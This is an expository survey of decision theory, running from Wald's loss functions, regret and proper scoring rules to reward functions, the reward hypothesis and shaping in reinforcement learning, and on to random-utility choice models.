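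A wartime problem led Wald to include the cost of the experiment itself. In 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy complained that tests of naval shells went on for thousands of rounds after an experienced officer could have seen which method of firing was better. Wald devised a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation. In his 1950 book, Wald defined risk as the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations.

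Ideally, one decision function would have the lowest risk in every state. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, proves that this happens only when the data reveal the right answer for certain. Otherwise the statistician needs some way of weighing the states against each other, and Wald used two:

1. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk, given a probability for each state. Once the data are in, this means choosing the action with the lowest average loss under the updated probabilities.
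2. A minimax solution minimises the highest risk in any state. It treats the problem as a game against Nature, although Wald granted that Nature can hardly be said to want to harm the statistician.

Wald thought that probabilities for the states often did not exist or were unknown, and he preferred the minimax rule in those cases. But he proved that, under fairly general conditions, for any decision function there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state. He regarded the probabilities in that theorem as a mathematical tool.

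The loss function has to come from outside statistics. Wald said that neither mathematics nor statistics determines its form, and that the loss can often be expressed in money. Evans doubts that data could show that a loss function is wrong. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of Wald's time, rejected the use of loss functions in scientific inference, where "we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments".

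Evans remarks that loss can be treated as negative utility. If L(s, a) is minus the vNM utility of the outcome of action a in state s, then minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility, and the axioms for preferences between lotteries justify the averaging. When the loss is an amount of money, they justify averaging only for someone who is indifferent to risk, unlike Bernoulli's merchant.

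### Regret

Many definitions of loss, including the one Evans uses, set the loss of a correct decision at zero. Savage followed the same convention in his 1951 review of Wald's book, where he defined the loss of an action in a given state as the most one could have earned in that state minus what one earned. This quantity is now called regret.

For Bayes solutions it makes no difference whether we use losses or regrets. To get from one to the other, we add or subtract some amount b(s) for every action in state s. This changes the average loss of every action by the same amount, the average of b(s), so the best action stays the same. Multiplying all the losses by one positive number is also harmless. For minimax solutions, however, the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose the person choosing a holiday gives these losses, compared with a perfect week:

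| | Loss in sun | Loss in rain | Largest loss | Regret in sun | Regret in rain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lake | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Rain costs her at least 8 wherever she goes, and regret leaves this out. The lake has the smaller maximum loss, but the mountains have the smaller maximum regret. If she instead has a probability for rain, both columns of numbers lead her to the mountains when it is below two thirds and to the lake when it is above. (Wald also allowed random choices. With these, minimax loss still selects the lake, but minimax regret selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the mountains.)

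Liu finds the same distinction in machine learning. A program that learns to choose routes from past data can ignore the lowest possible cost in each case, as long as the data record the true costs in full. It can't if the costs are known only within a range, or if an adversary sets them after seeing the decision.

Savage thought that individuals never need the minimax rule, because they always have some probabilities in mind. He defended it for groups, whose members may have no reason to favour one person's probabilities over another's.

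### Losses in different currencies

A loss function usually gives plain numbers without a unit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, show that the unit can affect how decisions rank, so one has to specify both the currency in which people pay the losses and the exchange rates. A fixed exchange rate would be harmless, since it multiplies every loss by the same number. The problem arises when the rate depends on the state. Suppose a company thinks two election results equally likely, and a euro will be worth $1.50 after the first and $1 after the second:

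| | Loss after the first result | Loss after the second result | Average in euros | Average in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | €10 = $15 | 0 | 5 | 7.50 |
| Decision B | 0 | €12 = $12 | 6 | 6 |

Decision A minimises the expected loss in euros and B minimises it in dollars. We would have to change the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 for the dollar calculation to favour A as strongly as the euro calculation does. This is the ambiguity between beliefs and state-dependent utilities again, so a statistician who infers a company's probabilities from its decisions must know whether it minimises expected loss in euros or dollars.

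### What errors cost and what a model minimises

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Failing to treat the disease has a loss of 10, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for treating and 10p for not treating. Treating is therefore better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. In machine learning, "loss" often has a different meaning.

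Many programs use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if false positives and false negatives carry the same loss. For a medical screening problem where the loss from a missed case is twice that from a false alarm, *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) calculates that using the correct threshold of one third reduces the expected loss by 17.4%.

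The doctor might get p from a model trained to minimise cross-entropy. This loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to what happened. When the model gives a patient a 5% chance of having the disease, the loss is 3.0 if she has it and 0.05 if she doesn't. The loss depends only on the prediction and the outcome, not on treatment or the costs of 10 and 1. If treatment becomes safer, the doctor should lower the threshold, but the model can stay as it is.

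Cross-entropy suits this purpose because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p and a model reports the probability as q. The slope of the average log loss is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. Log loss is therefore proper, meaning that reporting the true probability minimises the average loss. The squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for disease and 0 for none) is also proper, but the absolute difference is not. Its average is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A model that minimised it would report 0% for a patient with a 20% chance of disease,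 and the doctor would leave her untreated.

There is a further link between proper scoring rules and the costs of decisions. Suppose we don't know the costs in advance. For each threshold c between 0 and 1, set the cost of a false alarm at c and that of a missed case at 1 − c, which makes c the right threshold. If the patient is ill, a prediction of q leads to a missed case at every threshold above q. Adding up the costs over all thresholds, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on each, gives

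∫ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc from q to 1 = −ln q,

which is exactly the cross-entropy. The calculation for a healthy patient gives −ln(1 − q). Equal weights on all thresholds would give half the squared difference. A proper scoring rule can therefore stand in for a whole range of possible decisions.

### Surrogates and regularisation

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number or cost of a model's wrong decisions, because a small change to the model usually changes no decision, so the slope of that objective is zero almost everywhere. Programmers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, known as a surrogate loss. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists cross-entropy, squared loss, exponential loss and hinge loss as common choices. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf), where y is 1 or −1 for the two classes and f is the model's output.

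A surrogate is consistent if, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the expected cost of the decisions. Hinge loss is consistent when both errors have equal costs, but the output that minimises it shows only whether the disease is more likely present than absent. A doctor can't apply a probability threshold of 1/11 to that output, so training has to account for the unequal costs.

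With cross-entropy, one can put the costs in either place. If we multiply the loss for ill patients by 10, the best output for a patient with probability p is no longer p but

10p / (10p + 1 − p),

which exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds 1/11. One experimental set-up in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) works along these lines, weighting each example by its own cost in training and then using a threshold of 50%. Someone who combined the weighted model with a threshold of 1/11 would count the costs twice and treat patients whose chance of disease was only about 1%.

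Programmers often add a regularisation term, which penalises some feature of the model, such as large parameters, regardless of the model's errors. For the data 0, 0 and 9, the guess m that minimises the average squared error is 3. If we add ½m² to the quantity being minimised, the best guess falls to 2. The usual reason for the penalty is that a model fitted less closely to its training data often does better on new data, and one can add it without thinking that larger guesses are worse. So the quantity that training minimises can include terms that no one would count when judging the result.

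### When training losses and decision costs diverge

With the true probabilities, a doctor can make the best decision at any threshold. Real models only approximate them, and a proper scoring rule may then favour a model that leads to worse decisions. Suppose half the patients have an 8% chance of disease and the other half a 50% chance:

| | Prediction for the 8% group | Prediction for the 50% group | Average cross-entropy | Average cost of decisions |
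|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Second model | 8% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The first model's only error is small, but it crosses the 9% threshold, so the doctor treats patients who would be better off without treatment. The second model's larger error changes no decision.

Liu gives a similar example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the uncertain cost fairly well but recommends switching routes at the wrong point, while a line that fits less well recommends switching at the right point. Decision-focused learning tries to avoid this error by training the model on regret, or on a surrogate for it. Liu notes that this helps most when no model of the chosen type can match the true relationship. If one can, minimising prediction error usually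 finds it with less data.

In weather forecasting, squared error rewards forecasts that are too smooth. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, it incurs one penalty for missing the storm where it was and another for predicting it where it wasn't. A forecast with no storm incurs only the first. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out the effect for a single quantity with a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth, its expected squared error is

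σ² + 1 − 2ρσ,

which is lowest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the best forecast by this measure varies only 60% as much as the weather does. Small features suffer most. From a formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a displacement of 50 km costs over a thousand times more for a thunderstorm system than for a wave that spans much of the planet.

Subich and his co-authors replaced the squared error with a loss that separately penalises getting the amount of variation wrong at each scale and putting that variation in the wrong place. After further training with this loss, the AI weather model GraphCast could resolve features of about 160 km instead of 1,250 km and predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better. Squared error is still the right loss for someone who wants the average wind speed at a place. But an average of possible weather maps need not look like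 any of them, just as the average of 0, 0 and 9 is 3, which is not one of those values. Another remedy is to generate many forecasts and score them together. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, plus a term that encourages realistic variation at each scale.

In language models, the loss can diverge from the objective in another way. Programmers often train them on one worked solution per problem, although any correct solution would do. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a case with three possible answers to each question, of which the first two are correct. An expert gives each correct answer half the time, and one candidate model does the same. Each of the other models gives a probability of 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to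 the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. If no question occurs twice in the training data, one of these models happens to put 5/8 on every answer the expert gave. Its cross-entropy on the data is 0.47, against 0.69 for the model that copies the expert's probabilities, so training selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

This is consistent with cross-entropy being proper, because the selected model's average loss on new questions would be 1.27. The failure comes from fitting a finite set of examples with too many candidate models. To remedy it, Dhanakshirur and his co-authors add a regularisation term that penalises spreading probability over many options. The term raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49% to 58%. On short programming tasks, accuracy rose from 53% to 57% with a moderate penalty and fell back to 54% with a strong one. The best strength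 therefore has to be found by testing, since it is not determined by how bad each wrong answer would be.

Even a model that has a probability and is given the costs may fail to combine them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models decisions from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. Some of the decisions used the costs of 10 and 1 from the doctor's example. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it stated in the same answer. The stated probabilities also changed when costs were included, although the evidence was the same. Training on worked expected-cost calculations reduced the contradictions to under 2% for three of the models on familiar types of problem, but all the models did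 worse on unfamiliar types.

In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half of the problems. The evidence alone does not determine a threshold, so the right response was to give a probability and decline to decide. Without special training or written reasoning, the models identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

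## Reward functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of decisions, each of which can affect its later options, whereas a loss function for a medical test or a weather forecast usually scores one decision at a time. Programmers specify the program's goal with a reward, a number for each step, and the program learns to make the total as large as it can. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility corresponds to this total, not to the reward for a single step.

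### Reward, return and value

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The probability of each new state depends only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of a history as

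G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a policy is the average return of the histories that it might produce in its environment.

Suppose a person takes one holiday a year, with a reward of 0 for staying home, 0.8 for the lake and 1 for the mountains, and a discount factor of 0.9. Visiting the lake and then the mountains gives a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, and the reverse order gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. A policy that tosses a coin between these two plans has a value of 1.71, the average of their returns.

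A policy and an environment together produce a lottery whose outcomes are whole histories. The return assigns a number to each history and corresponds to vNM utility, so the value, which is the expected return, corresponds to expected utility. The reward for a step is only one term of a utility, like the utility of one good when a consumer's total utility is a sum. An agent that maximises value will therefore accept a low reward at one step if this leads to a higher expected return.

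### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals this is true of.

They describe a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. The goal does not mention the environment, which only limits the histories that an agent can bring about. To compare policies that run forever, they count one as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery over its histories so far is always at least as good. (Two policies that keep overtaking each other have no ranking under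 this rule.)

If the preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the vNM theorem supplies a utility u(h) for every history h. That is already enough for a trivial version of the hypothesis. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, and let the reward for that step be

u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add these rewards along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. The sum therefore ranks lotteries just as u does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction to divide any reward for a whole trajectory into rewards for its steps. This works only if the agent's representation of the past distinguishes between different beginnings of a trajectory.

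A reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to calculate it. Most learning algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and his co-authors add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed before every history in it. The axiom says that putting t first multiplies the difference between any two lotteries by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

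u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

We can state this without utilities. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both are coin tosses. Let A be a year with a lake holiday, B a year with a mountain holiday, and t a year at home. Each toss gives an even chance of a year at home first, and the tosses differ only in which holiday that year delays. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two tosses.

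Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The proof that the axioms are sufficient takes three steps:

1. The first four axioms give a vNM utility function. Choose its zero so that the empty history has a utility of 0.
2. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. In the fifth axiom, let A be any history h and B the empty history. Then u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula above.

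Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃),

which is a return with a discount that can vary from step to step. The preferences determine what kind of problem the agent faces. If γ(t) is always 1, it maximises a plain total, and if γ(t) is a constant below 1, it discounts in the usual way. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts. The proof is short enough to check by hand, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, accompanies it.

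### Why the discount has to vary

The variable discount comes from earlier work. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagined an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigned utilities to several walks and showed that no fixed discount fits them:

| Walk | Utility | Utility with rewards fitted at a fixed discount of 0.9 |
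|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, then down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, then down after one extra step | 70 | 70 |
| High path, then down both levels at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path, then down both levels after one extra step | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

With a fixed discount of 0.9, the first five walks determine the rewards. An extra step on the high path, for example, must have a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. These rewards put the last two walks in the wrong order, and Pitis proved that the same happens with every other fixed discount. A variable discount fits all seven walks if each step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and each step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

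Pitis derived this form of utility from the four vNM axioms and three others. One of the added three, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank future plans the same way before and after it takes the next action. The discount may exceed 1 for some steps, provided that outcomes far enough in the future stop mattering.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the way an agent reached a state make no difference to how it ranks what could happen next. They showed that utility then has the form r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) can be any positive number. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every m(t) equal to 1, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards. (An ordinary discount can still come in as a chance that the process stops after each step.)

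Under the strongest axiom in "Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making", utility depends only on the first and last states. It equals φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ. This suits chess but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

### When the past matters

Suppose a person likes variety and wants a different holiday each year. She prefers lake–mountains to lake–lake, and mountains–lake to mountains–mountains. These preferences are perfectly sensible, but no Markov reward on holidays fits them. The first preference requires

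r(lake) + γ(lake)r(mountains) > r(lake) + γ(lake)r(lake),

so the mountains must have a higher reward than the lake. By the same reasoning, the second requires the lake to have a higher reward than the mountains.

Under the fifth axiom, a first year at the lake should only shrink the difference between the two possible second years. Her preferences violate this because the first year decides which second year is better. They can still satisfy the vNM axioms, for example if she ranks lotteries by their average utility, with a plan worth 1 if its two holidays differ and 0 if they are the same.

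Adding last year's holiday to the state solves the problem. Each step then includes both last year's holiday and this year's, so a Markov reward can give 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat. The agent needs the same information to act, since it could not reliably alternate without remembering last year's holiday, whatever its reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found a similar failure by starting with policies instead of histories. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. For instance, suppose the states are summer and winter, and a person goes to the lake or the mountains each season but wants the two trips to differ. A reward would have to give both acceptable policies a higher value than "always the lake" and "always the mountains".

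Let S(lake) and S(mountains) be the rewards in summer, and W(lake) and W(mountains) those in winter. With a discount of γ, a year's return under the two acceptable policies is

S(lake) + γW(mountains) and S(mountains) + γW(lake).

Together, these equal the sum for the two unacceptable policies, because both sums contain the same four terms. So the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. Bowling and his co-authors call this the entailment type of counterexample, because whether an action is desirable depends on what the agent does elsewhere. They trace it to the fifth axiom.

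*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had such a set of acceptable policies. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.

In another counterexample from 2021, two policies always take the agent to a lake but would act differently in the mountains, which it never reaches. No reward function can make one policy better than the other from the usual starting point. This is not a defect if goals are preferences over histories, because both policies produce the same history.

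The goal may also belong to a designer who sees more than the agent does. The theorem still applies if we replace the agent's histories with the designer's, and the designer can then send the agent the resulting rewards. The theorem shows that the reward expresses the goal, but it does not show whether an agent trained on the reward will pursue that goal.

### How far preferences fix the reward

In the theorem, the reward is unique except for its unit. An ordinary vNM utility function also has an arbitrary zero, but here the empty history fixes the zero. Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, because histories differ in length. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it leaves a maze. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets 1 for each step inside and does best by never leaving.

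The preferences also determine the discount, unless the agent is indifferent between all histories. If one year at the lake has a utility of 0.8 and two years have a utility of 1.52, the second year adds 0.72, so the discount after a year at the lake is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9.

Yet programmers routinely change rewards in other ways to speed up learning. Suppose an agent starts at home and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the mountains, which takes two steps via the lake. With a discount of 0.9, this route is worth 9. To encourage the agent, a programmer adds a bonus of 4.5 for each arrival at the lake. The route is now worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, but walking back and forth between home and the lake is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, so the agent never goes to the mountains.

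Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to add such hints. The programmer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the lake has a potential of 5 and the other places have 0, going from home to the lake still brings a bonus of 4.5, but leaving the lake costs 5. A round trip from home adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The route to the mountains is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, as it was without the hints.

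Over a history of n steps, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero as n grows. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the environment.

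Shaping does not contradict the uniqueness of the reward, because it changes preferences between some finite histories. Without the hints, a single step from home to the lake has a return of 0, the same as a single step spent at home. With them, it has a return of 4.5. So how far the reward is fixed depends on what has to stay the same:

| What has to stay the same | Permitted changes to the reward |
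|---|---|
| Preferences between all lotteries over finite histories | Multiplying by a positive constant |
| The optimal policies, whatever the environment's transition probabilities | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding potential-based terms |
| The optimal policies in one known environment | Many others as well, such as lowering the reward for an action that is already worse |

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given problem.

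The same distinction affects how easy the reward hypothesis is to satisfy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the goal is only to follow a particular deterministic policy that needs no memory, a reward of 1 for the actions it prescribes and −1 for all others is enough. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and an optimal policy exists, some reward with a fixed discount gives that policy the same value and keeps it optimal. But that reward may rank worse policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters if the agent never finds the optimal policy.

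### Constraints, several objectives and risk

People often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within limits. Suppose someone wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that she stays within her budget on average. A trip brings an enjoyment of 1 and exceeds the budget by 1, while staying at home brings no enjoyment and leaves 1 unspent. Bowling and colleagues use these numbers to show that such a goal can violate independence:

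| Plan | Average enjoyment | Average left in the budget | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin toss between trip and home | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Equal chances of "trip for certain" and home | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Equal chances of "coin toss" and home | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

A traveller may prefer a coin toss between taking a trip and staying at home to a certain trip, because the certain trip breaks her budget. Independence requires her to keep this preference when each plan is mixed equally with staying at home, but she then prefers the mixture that includes the certain trip. Because her preferences violate independence, no reward can represent them, even one that depends on the whole history.

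Continuity can fail too. The example in the published paper mistakenly treats an allowed outcome as forbidden, but adding a dull trip, which brings no enjoyment and also exceeds the budget by 1, repairs it. A coin toss between the dull trip and home is allowed, so it ranks between the first coin toss and the dull trip for certain. But no mixture of the first coin toss and the dull trip is exactly as good as this second toss, since any chance of the dull trip takes the average over budget.

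Combining the two quantities into a single reward, such as enjoyment plus λ times the money left, does not work, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With this reward, the trip is worth 1 − λ and staying at home is worth λ. The agent always takes the trip if λ is below ½ and always stays at home if λ is above ½. At exactly ½, every plan is equally good, including the forbidden one. The best allowed plan is the coin toss, but a Markov decision process with a single reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

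Algorithms can still solve such problems by adjusting λ during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In Szepesvári's simulation, this works when λ changes faster than the policy. When the policy changes faster, it keeps swinging between the extremes.

A single reward can sometimes represent several objectives. A designer may want a driverless taxi to be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. If she can say how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, and likewise for the other pairs, a weighted sum of the three may serve as the reward. If she can't compare some outcomes, her preferences are incomplete. If she puts safety first and uses the other objectives only to break ties, her preferences violate continuity.

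Even a weighted sum can fail when objectives have different discounts. Suppose one plan brings 3 units of comfort and another saves 2 units of energy. Each unit counts equally now, but a one-step delay halves the value of comfort and leaves that of energy unchanged. The comfortable plan is better now (3 against 2) but worse after the delay (1.5 against 2). This violates the fifth axiom, under which waiting should not reverse a preference.

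Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Bowling and his co-authors consider an agent that gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximise the average return minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the return 1 every time and scores 1, but the agent has to remember the first reward to do this.

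They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the past reward to the state. This makes it possible to reward the best policy in this problem, but the agent's preferences still can't fit a reward in general, because they also violate independence. The agent prefers a certain return of 1 to a certain return of 0. But an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the agent prefers a certain return of 0 to that gamble.

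A vNM utility function that is concave in the total reward avoids this objection. Suppose an agent maximises the average square root of its total. If its total so far is 0, it is indifferent between gaining 1 for certain and an even chance of gaining 4 or 0. If it already has 5, it prefers the gamble, because the average of √9 and √5 is about 2.62, while √6 is about 2.45. These preferences violate only the fifth axiom, and adding the running total to the state fixes this completely, because the reward for each step can then be the increase in the square root of the total.

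One kind of risk aversion needs no such memory. If the utility of a total G is 1 − e^(−kG), with k positive, then placing a step with a payoff of x before a history with a total of G gives

1 − e^(−k(x + G)) = (1 − e^(−kx)) + e^(−kx)(1 − e^(−kG)).

This has the form r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with e^(−kx) as the discount. A negative payoff makes the discount greater than 1, which Pitis allows but Bowling and his co-authors do not. The function's coefficient of absolute risk aversion is k whatever the total, so the amount the agent already has does not affect which gambles it accepts.

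### Goals beyond Markov rewards

Recent work relaxes different parts of this framework. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to the syntax of a language and the preferences it expresses to the meaning. On their account, a reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards combine and what they rank. They also cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a return within a given range, which an agent can pursue if its state includes a running total of rewards.

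*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that can depend on the past. The axioms include a form of dynamic consistency, which requires that if two plans start the same way, and one plan's continuation is at least as good as the other's whatever state comes next, then that plan is at least as good now.

Some algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. This seems to conflict with the independence axiom, since a random choice between two policies can never have a higher expected utility than the better of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness from outside the agent. Its axioms cover only lotteries over deterministic plans, so they allow the agent to value randomness in its own choices.

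*Utility versus Reward function*, an online essay, shows that when the number of steps is finite and known, any utility function can be converted into a reward function that leads to the same choices, and vice versa. It argues that the conversion can fail for infinite histories, for example when utility is 1 if the agent never takes a certain action and 0 otherwise. The essay's own method of conversion fails in this case, but a penalty of 1 the first time the agent takes the action would give a total reward that differs from the utility only by a constant.

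Some utilities cannot be written as a sum of rewards, even ones that depend on the whole past. An example is a utility of 1 for visiting the mountains infinitely often and 0 for any other history. Suppose that some rewards did add up to this utility. An agent could visit the mountains every year until its total exceeded ⅔, which must happen because going there forever would bring the total to 1. It could then stay at home until the total fell below ⅓, which must happen because staying there forever would bring the total to 0. If the agent kept repeating this, it would visit the mountains infinitely often, but its total would never settle at 1.

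Linear temporal logic, which describes whole histories with terms such as "always" and "eventually", can easily express the goal of visiting the mountains infinitely often. But a utility defined on infinite histories may leave an agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Without discounting, pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing.

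Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which here means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. They extend AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a vast range of possible environments, gives simpler ones more weight and maximises its expected discounted reward. The extended version can maximise any continuous utility function, of which discounted reward is a special case.

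Some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations, so one has to decide how to value a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or to end the interaction before any reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If a broken-off history is worth only the rewards already received, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of ⅔. Another approach treats the break as ignorance about what happens next and assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward in this environment is 1, the risky policy's value rises to 4/3, which makes it better than the safe policy.

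No single way of specifying goals is best for every purpose. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of them by the rankings of policies that each can express. Linear temporal logic, long-run average rewards and reward machines, which add to the state a small memory (of last year's holiday, for example), can each express rankings that the other two can't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are generally too hard to optimise. Programs that learn a reward from people's comparisons often assume that the reward is Markov. Those that do can't capture a preference for variety unless the state includes the relevant part of the past.

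## Utilities estimated from inconsistent choices

People sometimes give different answers when they compare the same two options twice, so a program that learns a reward from their comparisons cannot treat every answer as a settled preference. Suppose we ask the person choosing between three holidays about each pair on many different days. She chooses the mountains over the lake 73% of the time and the lake over home 88% of the time. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and we can use the percentages to estimate the distances between the fixed values.

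### From choice frequencies to distances

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Whenever the person considers a holiday, its utility for her at that moment is a fixed value plus a random error, and she picks the holiday with the higher total. If the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and equally large for every holiday, she chooses x over y with probability

Φ(u(x) − u(y)),

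where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The unit of utility here is the standard deviation of the difference between two errors. A frequency of 73% corresponds to a gap of 0.61 and one of 88% to a gap of 1.17. The mountains are therefore 1.79 above home, and the lake is 1.17/1.79, or 0.66, of the way up.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a different curve in 1952. In their model the probability is

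σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

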